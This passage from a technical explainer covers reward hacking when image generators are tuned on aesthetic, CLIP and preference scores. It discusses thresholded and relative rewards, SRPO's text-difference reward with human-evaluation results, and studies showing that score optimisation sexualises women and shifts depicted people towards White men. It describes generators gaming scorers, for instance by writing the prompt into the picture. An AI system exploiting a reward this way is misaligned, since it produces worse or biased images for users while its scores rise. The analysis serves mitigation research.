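where e is again the image's embedding, w the aesthetic predictor's weights and p now the prompt's embedding. The combination is just another linear score on the same embedding, with the target direction a·w + c·p.

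Combining the two scores does make the target depend on the prompt, so prompts for wolves and toasters no longer have the same best image. In the invented example with w = (2, 1, 2), b = 5 and the text "a dog by the sea" at (0.8, 0.6, 0), maximising the aesthetic score alone gave 8.0 and a CLIP similarity of 0.73. With a = 1 and c = 3, the best embedding has a slightly lower aesthetic score of 7.8, but its CLIP similarity rises to 0.93, most of the way to the maximum of 1.

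A weighted sum of the aesthetic score and CLIP similarity can't contain any information that is missing from the CLIP image embedding. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a normal hand and a hand with six fingers, both scores will be nearly the same for the two pictures, and so will any weighted sum of them. If a texture moves the embedding towards both the aesthetic predictor's weight vector and the prompt's text embedding, the sum rewards it twice.

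Adding scorers from other sources helps only if their errors differ. Suppose that k scores each equal the true quality plus an error with standard deviation 1, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the scores then has an error with standard deviation

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

Averaging four equally accurate scorers halves the error of a single scorer if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging four scorers reduces the error only to 0.79 of a single scorer's, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 0.71. A network trained to detect warped limbs may therefore improve the combined reward more than a fourth preference model trained on similar images, because its errors are probably less correlated with those of the other scorers.

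A sum also lets a large gain on one score make up for a loss on another. The weights determine how much loss is acceptable, and they depend on each score's scale. Tuning often raises the aesthetic score by one point, but it can't raise cosine similarity by 1.0 for a picture that already matches its prompt. Some methods avoid fixed weights by looking for the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither score can rise without the other falling. Kim and colleagues report that DAS set a new front, with better combinations of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, which both depend on CLIP, than earlier methods gave.

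Shen and colleagues criticise balancing one scorer's bias against another's, as DanceGRPO does with CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. In their view, this adjusts the size of the reward without correcting the direction of training. The biases may cancel out in the pictures' average brightness or colour while leaving other faults that neither scorer penalises.

### Changing what earns the reward

Another method is to stop rewarding increases in a score once they no longer reflect better images. Hao and colleagues trained their prompt rewriter with no extra reward for a CLIP similarity above 0.28. A stricter version would round the similarity to a few levels, such as poor, fair and good. In GRPO, images at the same level would then have equal rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation couldn't turn tiny differences in their similarity into a strong training signal.

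The levels for rounding the score are hard to choose, because a cosine that indicates a good match for one prompt may not for another. A rounded score also has no useful gradient, so DRaFT and similar methods can't optimise it directly. A generator can still reach the top level by a shortcut, such as writing the prompt in the picture, but exaggerating the shortcut after that doesn't raise the reward.

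CLIP similarity can also be made relative, by asking how much better an image fits its prompt than it fits other texts:

relative score = exp(cos(e, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(e, p_j)/τ)

The sum runs over the prompt and a set of alternatives. This is the fraction used in CLIP's training loss, and an image gains nothing from being close to every text. The artificial image that Freiberger and colleagues made from random pixels had a cosine of about 0.54 with all ten painting titles, so each title would get about a tenth. The *Mona Lisa* has a cosine of only 0.32 with its own title and about 0.16 with *The Last Supper*. If its cosines with the other eight titles are also about 0.16, its own title gets almost 100 percent when τ is 1/100.

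The result depends on which alternative texts are used. Texts about unrelated things would test very little, and CLIP is poor at distinguishing a prompt from the same words in a different order. A generator could also learn to produce images with misleadingly high CLIP similarity to one text but not to the others.

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, uses the difference between two texts. It scores the same picture with the prompt preceded by wanted words, such as "realistic", and by unwanted ones, and subtracts:

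reward = e·C₁ − e·C₂ = e·(C₁ − C₂)

where e is the image vector and C₁ and C₂ are the two text vectors in a CLIP-like preference model. Shen and colleagues argue that a scorer's bias comes mainly from how it represents the image, so both terms contain it. If a reddish tint adds 0.01 to both, for example, the difference removes it. If the tint adds more to the match with "realistic", part of the bias remains.

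Subtraction also removes whatever the two text vectors have in common. For plain CLIP, that would include most of the gap between images and texts, so moving an image towards the text region in general would barely raise the reward. This method doesn't work with the LAION predictor, which doesn't use the text, because both terms would be equal and the reward would always be zero.

During training, SRPO also adds known noise to a finished picture, has the generator remove part of it, and then uses the known noise to remove the rest exactly. The recovered image is clear enough to score even when the noise is strong, so training isn't limited to the late steps that mainly affect texture. SRPO also applies rewards and penalties at different noise levels.

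Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human evaluation, which covered 500 prompts, with five annotators rating each one. The last three columns give the share of images rated excellent.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| New training procedure, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
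| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

With the ordinary reward, the HPSv2.1 score rose but the share of excellent images fell. SRPO's relative reward left the score unchanged, while the share of images rated excellent overall rose to more than five times the original. The improvement therefore came from what the reward compared, not from the new procedure alone, and the HPSv2.1 score did not reflect it.

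Shen and colleagues say that SRPO mitigates reward hacking. Their results support this for a short training run of ten minutes on 32 chips. The reward still keeps rising along the direction C₁ − C₂, so longer training could produce pictures that exaggerate whatever the scorer associates with "realistic". The control words also have to suit the generator's weakness. Asking for realism addressed a common complaint about FLUX, its artificial look, but the same words might do little for a generator whose main fault is miscounting objects.

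### Replacing the scorer

Learned preference models match human judgements more often than aesthetic scores or CLIP similarity do, but they have their own biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. A generator tuned on one of these models can acquire its bias as the score rises.

Optimisation can also introduce a less visible bias by sexualising images of women more than images of men. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) optimised the starting noise of three fast generators with several scorers, including LAION's predictor and CLIP. In one experiment, the prompts described people of a stated race and gender doing ordinary things, such as holding a cellphone, and a classifier checked whether the pictures had become sexualised. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of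 sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimising for the aesthetic score or ImageReward produced a similar gap with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

A second experiment used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that led the generator to produce, for example, an image of an Asian woman. They then raised each score and checked how a classifier labelled the person in the resulting image.

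| Scorer | Images of non-White people relabelled as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP similarity | 36.2% |

Images that initially showed a White person nearly always kept that label. With ImageReward, the gender label also changed from female to male in more than 39 percent of the images of women, compared with more than 26 percent with CLIP similarity.

When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, the non-White labels mostly remained. This suggests that disturbing the noise doesn't fully explain the changes seen when scores were raised. It could still contribute, because noise chosen to produce an Asian woman is unusual, and any disturbance might return the generator to its default doctor. The labels themselves are less certain. The classifier compares CLIP embeddings with averages from a database of portraits, so optimising CLIP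 or HPS could shift the embedding more than the visible face. That is less likely to explain the result for ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP, and the sample pictures show visible changes. Human raters didn't check the labels, and the experiments didn't cover generators with tuned weights.

The scorers also showed such preferences without any optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the text was negative, such as "dishonest". When the text named an occupation, the scorers tended to favour the gender that is more common in that job in the United States.

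A scorer that answers questions about the picture can still be biased. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows a given text. It ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. Its bias therefore depends on the text, so a test with only neutral prompts could miss it.

Staying close to the original generator offers little protection against these changes. The noise optimisation included a regularisation term, and the changes happened anyway. A KL penalty is weakest against pictures that the original generator often makes, so if most of its doctors are White men, making even more of them adds little to the penalty. If 60 percent are White men, for instance, making all of them White men gives a KL divergence of only log(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is less than a fifth of the 2.8 calculated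 for raising the wolves' aesthetic score by half a point.
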